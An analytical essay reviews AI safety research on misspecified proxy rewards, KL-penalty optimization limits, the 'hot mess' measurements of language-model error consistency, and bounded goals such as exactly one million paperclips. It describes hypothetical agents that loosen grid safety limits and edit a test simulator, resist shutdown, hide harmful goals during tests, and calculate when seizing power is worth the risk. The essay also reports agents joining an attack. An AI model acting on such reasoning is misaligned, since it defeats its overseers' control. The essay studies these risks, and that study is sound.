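Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is terrible learns nothing about a second blackout that differs by a single log entry. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and Theorem 2 partly removes it. They group outcomes into cells in which every outcome has the same true reward. The rewards of different cells are independent, and the agent knows the grouping. The formula stays the same, except that it uses the attainability of the most attainable *cell*, meaning the chance that a capable agent could produce any outcome inside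 it.

This can change the answer completely. Suppose one cell contains every outcome in which the grid runs normally and nothing else goes wrong, and a capable agent could achieve this 90 percent of the time. The minimum then falls to 2.6 bits, as in the last row of the table. The theorem no longer rules out a safe three-bit objective, but it doesn't prove that one would be safe, because it gives only a lower bound.

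Marklund and colleagues think generalization is unlikely to help this much, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case they consider, all the outcomes in a cell are attainable in exactly the same environments, so the cell is no easier to attain than any one of them. This seems wrong for the coding agent, where a cell can be easy to attain even though each log in it is nearly impossible. Which exact logs are attainable depends on what people type, but the agent could keep the grid running whatever they type.

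There is still a good argument that the theorem matters. All the outcomes in a cell must be equally good, but "the grid runs normally" describes many that are not, including the one with loosened limits and an edited simulator. The theorem's force therefore depends on how large a group of outcomes can be before it includes some that people would hate. If a few broad categories capture most of what matters, the theorem has little force. But if a capable agent can keep finding terrible exceptions within each category, the designer needs many small cells, and the bound becomes large again.

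### Goldilocks' Law

If the designer can't supply enough information, she can limit the optimization instead. In Theorem 3, the agent starts from $P_0$, an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, and pays a penalty for moving away from it. It chooses the distribution over policies, $P$, that maximizes

$$\lambda \times (\text{expected proxy reward}) - d_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

λ is the optimization pressure. At zero, the agent keeps to its default mixture, and as λ grows, the penalty matters less. To get the optimal mixture, the agent multiplies each policy's default probability by $e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$, where the score is the policy's expected proxy reward, and rescales the results to sum to one.

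Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer can convey, there is some proxy and some positive λ for which the agent does better than $V_0$, as long as the default policies sometimes differ in true value. They call this Goldilocks' Law because the best amount of optimization is more than none but less than the maximum.

In an invented example, the grid agent has a million default policies. About half are mediocre, with a proxy score of 0 and a true reward of 0.5. The rest are good, with a proxy score of 1 and a true reward of 0.7, except for one loophole policy with a proxy score of 10 and a true reward of 0.

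| Optimization pressure (λ) | Chance of the loophole | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 9,000 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.64 |
| 1.5 | 54% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 99% | 0.01 |

A little pressure helps because it moves the agent from mediocre policies to good ones. With more pressure, it abruptly shifts to exploiting the loophole. Judging safety by an average can also be misleading. At λ = 1 the agent has its best average in the table, but it is about 12,000 times as likely to choose the disastrous policy as it is by default. A quantilizer is more cautious in this respect because it directly limits how much more likely any action can become.

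Theorem 3 proves only that a suitable proxy and a suitable λ exist. The proof uses a convenient proxy, made of a faint copy of the true reward plus unrelated random noise, and applies a tiny amount of pressure. The improvement over $V_0$ might also be tiny, and the theorem doesn't show how a designer could find the right λ for the proxy she has.

Real proxies also have systematic errors. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct a simple example in which a reward function slightly confuses what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. Optimizing that reward leads to severe misalignment.

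### KL penalties in practice

Developers already use KL penalties when they train language models on human feedback. They reward the model for answers that a reward model scores highly and penalize it for moving away from the base model it started as. The protection this gives depends partly on how large the reward model's errors can be.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are not especially rare. Suppose a nonsensical answer gets a score of a million. A model that gives it once in 10,000 tries raises its average score by about 100, yet it hardly differs from the base model and so incurs almost no penalty. In this way, a model can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than before. "Catastrophic" in the title refers to this lack of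 improvement, not to a large-scale disaster. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, optimization with a weak enough penalty does produce good results.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, which is reassuring about those models. A ceiling on the goal also helps directly in this case. They point out that a bounded reward function prevents this failure, since no answer can then score a million.

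Another problem with the default behavior is that a language model only approximately imitates people its developers might trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proves that staying close to such an imitation doesn't guarantee staying close to the people it imitates, at least when the imitator is an idealized Bayesian predictor. An action that a careful engineer would never take may be only unlikely for the imitation, and optimization can then make it common.

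Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) partly answer the question of how much pressure is safe in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a setup close to that of Marklund and colleagues. They find that the permitted KL divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model. In their simplest case, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 roughly doubles the divergence the data can support.

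They tested part of this with a large reward model in place of human judges. Smaller models were trained on its preferences and then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each prompt. The highest true reward they reached grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, much as the theory predicts. This is useful for ordinary chat answers. But the theory assumes that true rewards follow a bell curve and measures the average improvement, so developers can't use it to work out how to avoid a rare disaster.

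### A limit on the agent or a limit on the goal

Theorem 3 limits the agent's capability rather than its goal, and Marklund and colleagues never model a modest goal. Theorem 1 allows goals with a ceiling, because the proxy can be any function of the outcome. For example, the proxy could give the grid agent a score of 1 for any year with fewer than five outages and 0 otherwise. Many policies might then tie for the best score, and the result would depend on how the agent breaks the tie.

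In the model, the agent breaks ties by going down a fixed list of outcome distributions and bringing about the first one it can reach. The list contains no information about what people want. An agent whose proxy is zero everywhere gains nothing from any action, but it still steers the world into an arbitrary state and performs no better than the robot with the random scores.

That is a strange way for an indifferent agent to behave. If it broke ties by doing nothing, the zero proxy would be perfectly safe, though useless, despite containing no information, and Theorem 1 would no longer hold. The theorem is therefore not evidence against combining an easily satisfied goal with a harmless default. But the combination works only if the agent is actually indifferent between its options, and a maximizer isn't if it can still make success slightly more likely, as the house-selling agent can.

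The objective in the model is also fixed before the agent starts learning. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers could keep updating it by correcting the agent as it works, letting it ask questions, or having it learn from what it observes. An engineer could change the grid agent's objective if she noticed the edited simulator in time and the agent accepted the change. Neither is certain, so this is a research direction and not yet a solution. But it means that limiting capability is necessary only if the objective stays fixed.

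### Where to put the limit

The agent in Theorem 1 is also an exact maximizer, which no trained system is. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, criticize the common belief that training produces a model that satisfies its objective. A network may be unable to represent the ideal solution, its training data are only a sample of the situations it will meet, and training stops before finding the best available weights. For example, a model that learns to recognize insects from photographs taken among leaves may fail when an insect appears against an unusual background. So even a model trained on a perfect objective would do something slightly different from what the objective specifies.

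This makes the theorem harder to apply to real systems, but it doesn't make them safe. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether a trained AI behaves as if it were optimizing a consequentialist objective. If it does, the errors from training add to the errors in the proxy.

Maier and colleagues argue that strong optimization becomes harmful when these combined errors have heavier tails than the true goal. Since nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can measure the tails or predict when optimization will become harmful. They conclude that developers need a principled way to limit optimization, such as stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or restricting the model's size.

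Their case for caution is good, but they go too far in calling the harmful regime a plausible default. Not knowing how heavy the tails are is no reason to think they are heavy. The proposed remedy has a similar problem, because a developer who can't find the breaking point also can't tell how large a safety margin is.

In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a proposal from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz would limit particular abilities instead of optimization in general. He imagines a "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities", in which a system is strong enough at some things to be very valuable but too weak at others to cause a catastrophe. The system would work within a domain its operators understand, and they could interrupt it. For instance, an AI system that searches for new drugs would need to understand chemistry and design experiments, but it would be bad at persuading people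 and unable to copy itself to other computers.

Such systems can exist. Mateusz cites AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and can do little else. He also points to gaps in the general models of early 2025, such as one that could answer doctoral-level questions but couldn't play perfect tic-tac-toe. Those gaps are weak evidence about today's models, and developers who wanted to rely on such gaps would have to create them on purpose.

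Mateusz concedes that in many domains, including software for life-critical systems, the abilities that do good are hard to separate from the ones that do harm. With the power grid, for example, the utility company could stop its coding agent from editing the simulator, and the altered code might then fail its tests. But an agent that maintains the shutdown software must be able to change the safety limits, and knowing how to set them correctly includes knowing how to loosen them.

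## Measuring whether language models fail at random or in one direction

The agent in Marklund and colleagues' theorem pursues the wrong objective flawlessly, while the harmless robot with random weights falls over. Today's language models fit neither description. They can do a lot of useful work, but the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. If most of their failures are inconsistent in this way, a powerful AI may be more likely to cause accidents than to work steadily toward something nobody wants.

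### The hot mess theory

The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) noticed that many arguments about misaligned superintelligence assume that a very intelligent AI would also be very coherent, meaning that nearly everything it did would serve one well-defined goal. He doubted this because people seem to be the most intelligent creatures on Earth, and they constantly sabotage their own plans. He proposed that behavior tends to become less coherent as intelligence increases, and called this the "hot mess theory".

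To test this, Sohl-Dickstein asked five scientists to rank 60 animals, well-known people, organizations and machine learning models by intelligence, and six other people to rank them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent. He called this a pilot study, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. He also pointed out that people may find it harder to work out what an intelligent creature is trying to do, so its sensible actions look incoherent.

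Even if the theory is true, it is only limited reassurance. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By that formula, an AI with ten times the capability and half the coherence is still five times as effective. One commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* thought the argument amounted to the claim that powerful agents can't harm weaker ones, which is obviously false.

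### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the survey with measurements of language models. The work came out of a fellowship program at Anthropic, and Sohl-Dickstein was one of the authors. They used a standard statistical method that splits error into two parts. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high has bias, and one whose reading changes each time someone steps on it has variance. For a language model, they asked the same question many times and measured how far the average answer was from the correct one (bias) and how much the individual answers varied around that average (variance):

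$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{Incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and approaches 1 as its mistakes become completely scattered.

Suppose two models repeatedly take a test of ten questions, each with four possible answers, and both average six out of ten. The steady model always gets the same six right and gives the same wrong answers to the other four. The scattered model has a 60 percent chance of getting each question right, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random.

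We can calculate the error by writing each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. The squared distance from the correct answer is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so both models' average error is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The scattered model's average answer is 0.6 for the correct option and about 0.133 for each wrong one, so its squared bias is 0.4² + 3 × 0.133², or about 0.21, and the remaining 0.59 is variance.

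| | Steady model | Scattered model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 6 out of 10 | 6 out of 10 |
| Error per question | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Squared bias | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.59 |
| Incoherence | 0% | 73% |

Hägele and colleagues used a version of this calculation based on KL divergence for most of their multiple-choice results, but the squared-distance version gave similar results.

Incoherence measures how much of a model's error is random, not how often the model fails, so a model that makes one random mistake in a million attempts is almost completely incoherent. Bias isn't evidence of a wrong goal, since a model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia probably just has a fact wrong.

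### Longer reasoning, more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, whose largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters. They did this in the summer of 2025, so the models are now well behind the best. The tasks were:

- multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge;
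- 500 software problems from SWE-bench, where an agent edits real code and automated tests check the result;
- safety questions about, for example, whether the model would accept being shut down or having its objectives changed.

The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question or problem. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt.

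The clearest result is that errors were more incoherent on questions where models wrote longer reasoning, on average, before answering. The same happened on the coding problems as agents took more actions. Hard questions might produce both long reasoning and scattered answers, so the paper also compares attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was about as accurate as the shorter half but much more incoherent.

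*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation for why longer attempts end in more varied answers, and it would apply to any reasoner, not just a language model. A short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long one can make almost any of them look plausible.

Another experiment also suggests that longer reasoning doesn't itself cause incoherence. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, whereas it should have risen if longer reasoning made errors more scattered. A model may instead reason for longer when it is already uncertain. Either way, long reasoning is a useful warning that another attempt might end differently.

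### Do larger models fail more randomly?

The results for model size are mixed. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. The larger models still made fewer mistakes, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of their remaining error. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not become more incoherent with size on the hardest questions.

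A toy experiment gave a cleaner result. Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to imitate an algorithm that finds the bottom of a four-dimensional bowl by taking small steps downhill. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters and learned from about 20,000 example paths. Larger networks got closer to the bottom, and bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

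This is weak evidence about misaligned goals. Every training example led to the true bottom of the bowl, so the networks had no wrong goal to learn. The "variance" is also of a different kind, because it came from comparing 4,096 starting points. The networks always chose their most likely next output, so repeating a run from the same point would give the same path.

### The dispute over "incoherence"

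RobertM (2026), writing on the forum LessWrong, objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the technical definition of incoherence has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. By this definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent, while a superhuman AI whose rare mistakes are nearly all random is extremely incoherent, even though those mistakes don't show that it can't pursue a goal.

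He also thought the announcement on Anthropic's website exaggerated the findings by drawing conclusions about superintelligence from tests of much weaker models and playing down how often larger models had been equally or more coherent. A member of the research team agreed that parts of the writing overstated the implications, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. That name excludes two other meanings of coherence: making few errors, and making errors that fit together within a single attempt. The team later revised the paper and the announcement. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", but the abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* listed by ICLR still uses "incoherence".

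Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the announcement, which he said the team had put together hastily, but he defended the paper. He said two of the three comparisons of intelligence and incoherence showed a clear positive relationship and the third was mixed. But the two clear ones are the opinion survey and the toy experiment, which are the least informative about real AI systems. His stronger point was that the result for task length is very consistent. People will give smarter models longer tasks, so those models' errors may become more scattered even if greater intelligence doesn't itself make errors more scattered.

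They also disagreed about whether training will produce coherent optimizers. Hägele and colleagues argued that language models are not naturally optimizers, because almost none of the possible systems that change over time consistently pursue a fixed goal. RobertM replied that almost none of them produce grammatical English either, yet language models do, because developers train them to. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the comparison but said that developers train models to make fewer errors of every kind, which doesn't determine whether the remaining errors will be biased or random. That seems right, but it leaves the question open, and results from easy-to-score tests may not settle it.

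The most important disagreement was about deception. RobertM argued that an AI hiding a harmful goal would behave well during tests, so its measured errors could be few and random. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such an AI would count as biased, because it would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted. This is true once the AI acts on its goal, but a test measures only what the AI does during the test. The experiments therefore provide evidence about models that make mistakes while trying to do the task, but little about models that are waiting for an opportunity to act on a hidden goal.

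One commenter gave a good reason to take the results seriously anyway. A common fear is that training will make an AI broadly capable before it reliably gives the AI the right goal. Such an AI should usually fail in the same direction, because it would competently pursue the wrong goal. If failures on unfamiliar tasks are mostly random, that is some evidence against this scenario, although the commenter considered it extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI.

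### Errors the tests leave out

Multiple-choice questions and coding problems come with correct answers or tests to pass. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, objected that consistency measured against such targets can't support broad conclusions about how organizations should govern AI, because in actual use the situation keeps changing and often nobody has written down the right answer.

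This gap matters a great deal for the argument about proxies. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts:

$$\text{Bias} = \text{Bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{Bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

The first part is the difference between what the model does on average and what its training objective rewards, and the second is the difference between that objective and what the designers wanted. Hägele and colleagues believe the second part was negligible in their tasks. They worry that it will dominate as models improve when developers specify an objective badly, because better models will have less variance and follow the objective more closely.

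The power-grid agent from Marklund and colleagues' example would fail in this way, and a more reliable agent would loosen the safety limits more consistently. The hot mess results are therefore compatible with the theorem. In the revised announcement, Hägele and colleagues also say research on badly specified objectives becomes relatively more important if other failures are mostly random.

### Later studies

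Later studies have measured consistency in different ways, with mixed results. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on reworded versions of the same questions. Larger models answered more consistently, as did models that reasoned before answering, but even these often changed their answers.

Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, sampled 20 answers per question and studied the cases where the most common answer was wrong. The wrong answers tended to concentrate on a single option, especially for larger models and models built for reasoning. Selecting cases this way guarantees some concentration, but it doesn't obviously explain why larger models showed more of it.

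This need not contradict Hägele and colleagues. Suppose a model gives the right answer 45 percent of the time and the same wrong answer the other 55 percent. All its wrong answers are identical, so Shen and Yao's measure is at its maximum. But 45 percent of the model's error, calculated by squared distance, comes from variance, because the model switches between the right answer and the wrong one.

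Studies of agents find substantial inconsistency too:

- *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared four models over 8,000 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the most accurate and the most consistent, with an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions per task, compared with 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. On hard tasks, however, consistency was usually a bad sign. Of 61 cases where a model behaved consistently on a hard task, the scoring marked 52 as wrong, though about 30 percent of those were correct answers in a different form.
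- *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) had newer agents repeat 50 tasks. The results varied on 18 percent of the tasks for the steadiest agent, GPT-Sol, and on 46 percent for Sonnet.
- *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) removed the deliberate randomness from how models choose their next words. This did not consistently make agents more reliable, and small, irrelevant changes to the computer's environment made them less so.

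These results suggest that greater capability doesn't automatically remove inconsistency or add to it. None of the three agent studies divides errors into bias and variance, so they can't show which is becoming a larger share of total error.

### Random choices can lead to competent harm

The robot with random weights is harmless because its randomness affects every movement, so it never completes a plan. A language model's randomness varies behavior that is already competent, and a small random difference early on can lead the model to choose another plan and carry it out well. In this respect the model is closer to Turner's skilled Pac-Man player than to the robot.

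Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found something similar in written answers. When a model made up a fact, it then treated the invention as true, and its next claim was more likely to be false. In the smallest Qwen3 model tested, a false claim made the next one 8 percent more likely to be false. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the increase was 71 percent, although the larger model made up facts less often overall. Mistakes can therefore occur at random across attempts and still persist within a single attempt.

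An agent with real tools may do serious damage in a single attempt. Suppose an agent that frees disk space for hospitals deletes the only copy of the patient records once in every 1,000 runs. A test of 30 runs, as many as Hägele and colleagues used, would miss the problem 97 percent of the time. If hospitals then ran the agent 10,000 times, the chance of at least one deletion would be more than 99.99 percent. An agent that deleted the records every time would fail on the first test run, and nobody would deploy it.

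This counts against Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 suggestion that incoherent AI is less likely to surprise people because its faults will be obvious throughout development. His reasoning holds for frequent mistakes but not for rare ones. He did acknowledge that incoherent AI has risks, which he compared to industrial accidents.

Inconsistency could make it harder for language models to take power. A long plan to do so might require thousands of copies of a model to work toward the same end for months, and copies that drifted toward different goals would probably get in one another's way. But this protection disappears if training gives the copies the same goal, or if they can communicate and agree on one. In an incident in July 2026, more than half of over 1,000 OpenAI agents joined the same attack.

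Random errors are also easier to correct than biased ones, if there is time to do so before anything irreversible happens. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. The hospital agent could likewise draw up three plans independently and delete only the files that appear in at least two of them. If each plan had a 1 in 1,000 chance of including the patient records, the chance of deleting them would fall to about 3 in a million. But Shen and Yao's results suggest that plans from the same model would often contain the same mistakes. If the model consistently mistook the records for temporary files, all three plans would list them for deletion.

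## An AI told to make exactly one million paperclips

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI that runs a factory and has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, so it turns the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. He argued that a powerful maximizer told to make exactly one million paperclips could be just as destructive, because it might never stop checking whether it had made the right number.

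### The agent that keeps counting

In Bostrom's example, an AI whose goal is to make at least one million paperclips keeps making them after it reaches a million. A sensible agent is never completely certain of a fact about the world, because its sensors may be faulty or its memories false. Making more paperclips slightly raises the probability that at least a million exist, and the AI loses nothing by doing so.

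Asking for *exactly* one million removes the reason to make extras, but the AI still can't be certain that it has met the goal. It can count the paperclips, count them again and inspect each one for defects. It can also build more computers, in case better thinking reveals a mistake it has missed. Each step raises its expected score a little, so it has no reason to stop. Bostrom called this "infrastructure profusion", because the harm comes from everything the AI builds to make sure it has met the goal. He thought a target range would fail for the same reason, and he doubted that a satisficing rule would help.

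Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, makes a similar argument using Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Soares imagines that the broom runs a program that looks for actions with a high expected score. The score depends only on whether the cauldron is full, so extra buckets earn no extra points. But if the broom is 99.9 percent sure that the cauldron is full, it will use any spare resources to become slightly surer. It keeps fetching water in case the cauldron leaks, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim.

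Mickey can't rely on an off switch either, because the broom, like the machine sent to fetch coffee, has a reason to stay on. Soares considers changing the goal so that once someone presses a suspend button, the broom scores points for staying off. The broom would then have a reason to cause or prevent the press, depending on which goal is easier to achieve. If designers adjusted the scores so that the broom expected the same score either way, it would leave the button alone, but it would also accept a software update that disconnected the button.

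These arguments show that more checking has some value to such an agent. Whether that value justifies seizing a planet depends on the effort and risk involved, and Bostrom was writing about an AI so far ahead of everyone else that nobody could stop it. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that the silliness of the example shows how little effort and risk Bostrom imagines takeover would involve. If the attempt carried even a 1 percent chance that people would shut the AI down and destroy its paperclips, taking over the world to recount them would look much less attractive.

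### When takeover is worth the risk

A simple calculation shows how much difference the ceiling makes. Suppose the AI's ordinary plan is to build a factory, count the paperclips and stop, and that this plan fails with a small probability ε. The AI could instead try to take over the world and use its resources to guarantee that it meets the target. The takeover succeeds with probability *q*. If it fails, people shut the AI down and it misses the target.

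An agent that cares only about the target scores 1 if it meets the target and 0 if it doesn't. It prefers takeover when

$$q > 1-\varepsilon$$

Now take an agent that always wants more paperclips and would get *N* times as many by taking over. It prefers takeover when

$$qN > 1-\varepsilon$$

If the ordinary plan fails once in 1,000 times, the results are:

| What a successful takeover is worth, compared with a successful ordinary plan | Chance of success needed to make takeover attractive |
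|---|---|
| The same (the agent only wants its target met) | more than 99.9% |
| 10 times as much | more than about 10% |
| 1,000 times as much | more than about 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 times as much | more than about 1 in a million |

An AI with an even chance of taking over the world would therefore stay in the factory if it wanted a million paperclips, but rebel if it wanted as many as possible. The bounded goal has this large benefit even if the AI isn't a satisficer. The example also illustrates Thorstad's point that agents may not pursue power even when it would be useful to them.

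A fixed target offers less protection as takeover becomes nearly certain to succeed. An AI with such a target rebels when takeover is less likely to fail than the ordinary plan. A more capable AI may be better at seizing power, but it is also better at making and counting paperclips, so it has less to gain from takeover. If takeover fails once in 1,000 times and the factory fails once in a billion, the AI keeps using the factory. A plan that people are trying to stop seems more likely to go wrong than a recount, so the target could still prevent takeover by quite capable systems. In Bostrom's extreme case, takeover can't fail, so even the smallest doubt about the paperclips is enough to make the AI rebel.

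The protection also depends on the AI having something to lose. Suppose it makes the paperclips first, and only then considers a takeover to check them. If the takeover works, the AI can correct any mistake, which raises its chance of having met the target by ε. If the takeover fails, there is some probability *d* that the finished paperclips are lost as a result. Takeover is now attractive when

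$$q\,\varepsilon > (1-q)\,d\,(1-\varepsilon)$$

If a failed takeover always costs the AI its paperclips, this reduces to the earlier condition. If the paperclips are fairly safe, the AI can accept much worse odds. With ε still at 1 in 1,000:

| Chance that a failed takeover costs the AI its finished paperclips | Chance of success needed to make takeover attractive |
|---|---|
| 100% | more than 99.9% |
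| 10% | more than 99.0% |
| 1% | more than 90.9% |
| 0.1% | more than about 50% |
| 0.01% | more than 9.1% |
| 0 | any chance at all |

An agent that has finished its task, and whose work will last whatever happens next, may be more willing to take risks than one that is still working, because it has very little to lose, even if the possible gain is also tiny.

### Milk, deadlines and yearly targets

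Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own mind would delay the delivery, so doing either seems irrational.

But the AI could do its checking after the delivery. Once the milk is on the doorstep, the AI has no reason to hurry, but it may still be unsure whether it went to the right house. If it finds a mistake, it can deliver again, since late milk is better than none. The AI is then in the same position as the one counting paperclips. It may even have less to lose, because after someone has drunk the milk, a failed takeover can't undo the delivery. Gallow himself found that agents with randomly selected desires lean toward choices that leave less to chance, as repeated checking does.

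A fixed deadline works better. If the goal is to deliver milk within ten minutes, then after ten minutes the AI has either succeeded or failed, and more checking can't change the result. Carlsmith makes the same point about fetching coffee in five minutes. If the AI can't take over the world in five minutes, trying to do so won't help it fetch the coffee.

How much a deadline helps therefore depends on how quickly the AI could seize power and use it. A five-minute deadline is probably safe for any system likely to exist soon. But developers also want AI to run companies and carry out research projects, and power would be useful to an AI trying to make money over the next year. Carlsmith still considers it a weak point that the classic arguments for AI risk often assume an AI will care about the entire future, since training it to care about next year's profits doesn't imply that.

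A strict maximizer might also be unsure that its clock is right. If it thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the deadline hasn't passed, and it has no other goal, then only that possibility affects its choices, and the earlier calculation applies again. Switching the program off at the deadline would solve this problem, unless the AI had already started another program to continue the work.

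Another possible fix is to repeat the target, for example by asking for exactly one million paperclips every year. If an AI that has finished this year's paperclips tries to seize the planet to recount them, it puts next year's at risk, because people may fight back and close the factory. That is far more likely than a mistake that has survived thousands of recounts, so the AI should leave the finished paperclips alone.

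However, a repeated target also gives the AI more to gain from power. Suppose people have a 2 percent chance each year of closing the factory for good, and a successful takeover would remove this risk. If the AI cares about only one year, takeover is attractive only if it is more than 98 percent likely to succeed. Over 50 years, the ordinary plan meets the target in about 31 years on average, so a chance of about 62 percent is enough. If the target has no final year, the ordinary plan gives an average of 49 successful years, while a takeover might give millions. The AI then behaves like the agent that always wants more, even though each year's target has a ceiling.

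### Limits on scope and competing aims

Designers could also limit the AI's resources. In the comments on *Superintelligence 12*, the notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, readers suggested limiting its energy, working area and computing time. One also suggested that the AI should accept being 89 to 95 percent certain, which would make it a satisficer. The other limits share a weakness if designers write them into the goal, because the AI then has to make sure that it stayed within them as well as that it made the paperclips.

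Limits on resources can have loopholes too. Soares warns that a broom told to suspend itself might start a second program to fill the cauldron, then technically obey by suspending itself. An AI with an energy limit might similarly get another machine to do the work. A physical limit on the power supply would be harder to evade.

Competing aims seem more promising. Carlsmith imagines someone whose two aims are to spend the next week with their family and to make a single paperclip. Taking over the world to check the paperclip would mean leaving home for a month of hacking and construction. This person would understandably stay home and be slightly less sure about the paperclip.

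The other aim has to matter only a little to make a takeover not worthwhile. Suppose the paperclip and the week are equally valuable, every minute of the week counts equally, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that something is wrong with the paperclip. Removing all doubt about the paperclip is then worth only a thousandth of a week, or about ten minutes. If a takeover would take longer than that, it isn't worth doing even if it is certain to succeed. An agent that valued a takeover at 1,000 paperclips would give up the whole week for it. Competing aims therefore protect people much better from an AI with a bounded goal than from one with an unbounded goal.

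Additional modest goals help only if they conflict with taking over. An AI that also wants a thousand staples has more to count, but no new reason to avoid taking over. Carlsmith concedes that a powerful enough AI might manage to take over while satisfying a modest goal such as spending a week at home, and a single open-ended goal could still outweigh several modest ones.

Carlsmith also considers an AI's "inhibitions", meaning its reluctance to do things such as lying or killing on the way to power. In the classic argument, a very powerful AI has so many ways to take over that it can find one its inhibitions don't cover. An AI with only a few ways to take over might find that its inhibitions cover them all. In that case, even fairly crude training against deception could be enough to stop it.

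A commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that an AI can also get what it wants lawfully, by selling its labor and buying paperclips. Another commenter expects a misaligned AI to place almost no value on any peaceful option. That may be true of an AI that wants the whole universe, but one that wants only a million paperclips could buy them for less than the price of a new car.

### Keeping an AI content

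If an AI wants so little, its developers could simply provide it. Redwood Research's satiation proposal compares such wants to hunger. Hunger doesn't make people good, but it is harmless when they have enough to eat. But almost anyone would steal to avoid starving. Similarly, an AI that wants high marks is more likely to cheat or resist its developers if it can't get high marks any other way.

The developers first have to find out what the AI wants. Redwood Research suggests letting it choose between a guaranteed reward and a gamble on something better, then increasing the guaranteed reward until the AI prefers it.

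A small trial with Claude Opus 4.6 shows how difficult the first step could be. The model had to answer a history question and could choose between a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for good work, and a 90 percent chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wanted most. It picked the donation in one conversation and declined to choose in the other. Both times it denied having preferences of this kind. The denial may have been accurate, or the model may have concluded that its developers wouldn't like an honest answer. Two conversations are too few to tell which, and Redwood Research calls finding out what an AI wants a key barrier to the proposal.

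A contented AI might also work less hard. Redwood Research thinks a little more training could fix this, but warns that the AI might then adapt and no longer be satisfied by the same payments.

Bostrom's argument applies to the contented AI as well. He considered a machine that wants only a high reward signal, and argued that it would gather resources to protect its future rewards, since getting top marks today doesn't guarantee them tomorrow. The contented AI has to consider whether its developers will keep their promise, just as the paperclip AI has to consider whether its factory is reliable, and people often break promises. This matters much less if the AI cares only about its mark for the current task, which is the case Redwood Research mainly has in mind. But an AI that wants its developers to store its weights forever would care about anything that could ever happen to those weights.

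Many AI systems may not have cheap wants to begin with. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill therefore propose, in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), that developers train AI systems to get less and less value from each extra dollar. Suppose an AI has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe. If it values every unit of resources equally, the developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it loyal. Their alternative is an AI with this utility function, where *w* is its wealth in dollars:

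$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w}$$

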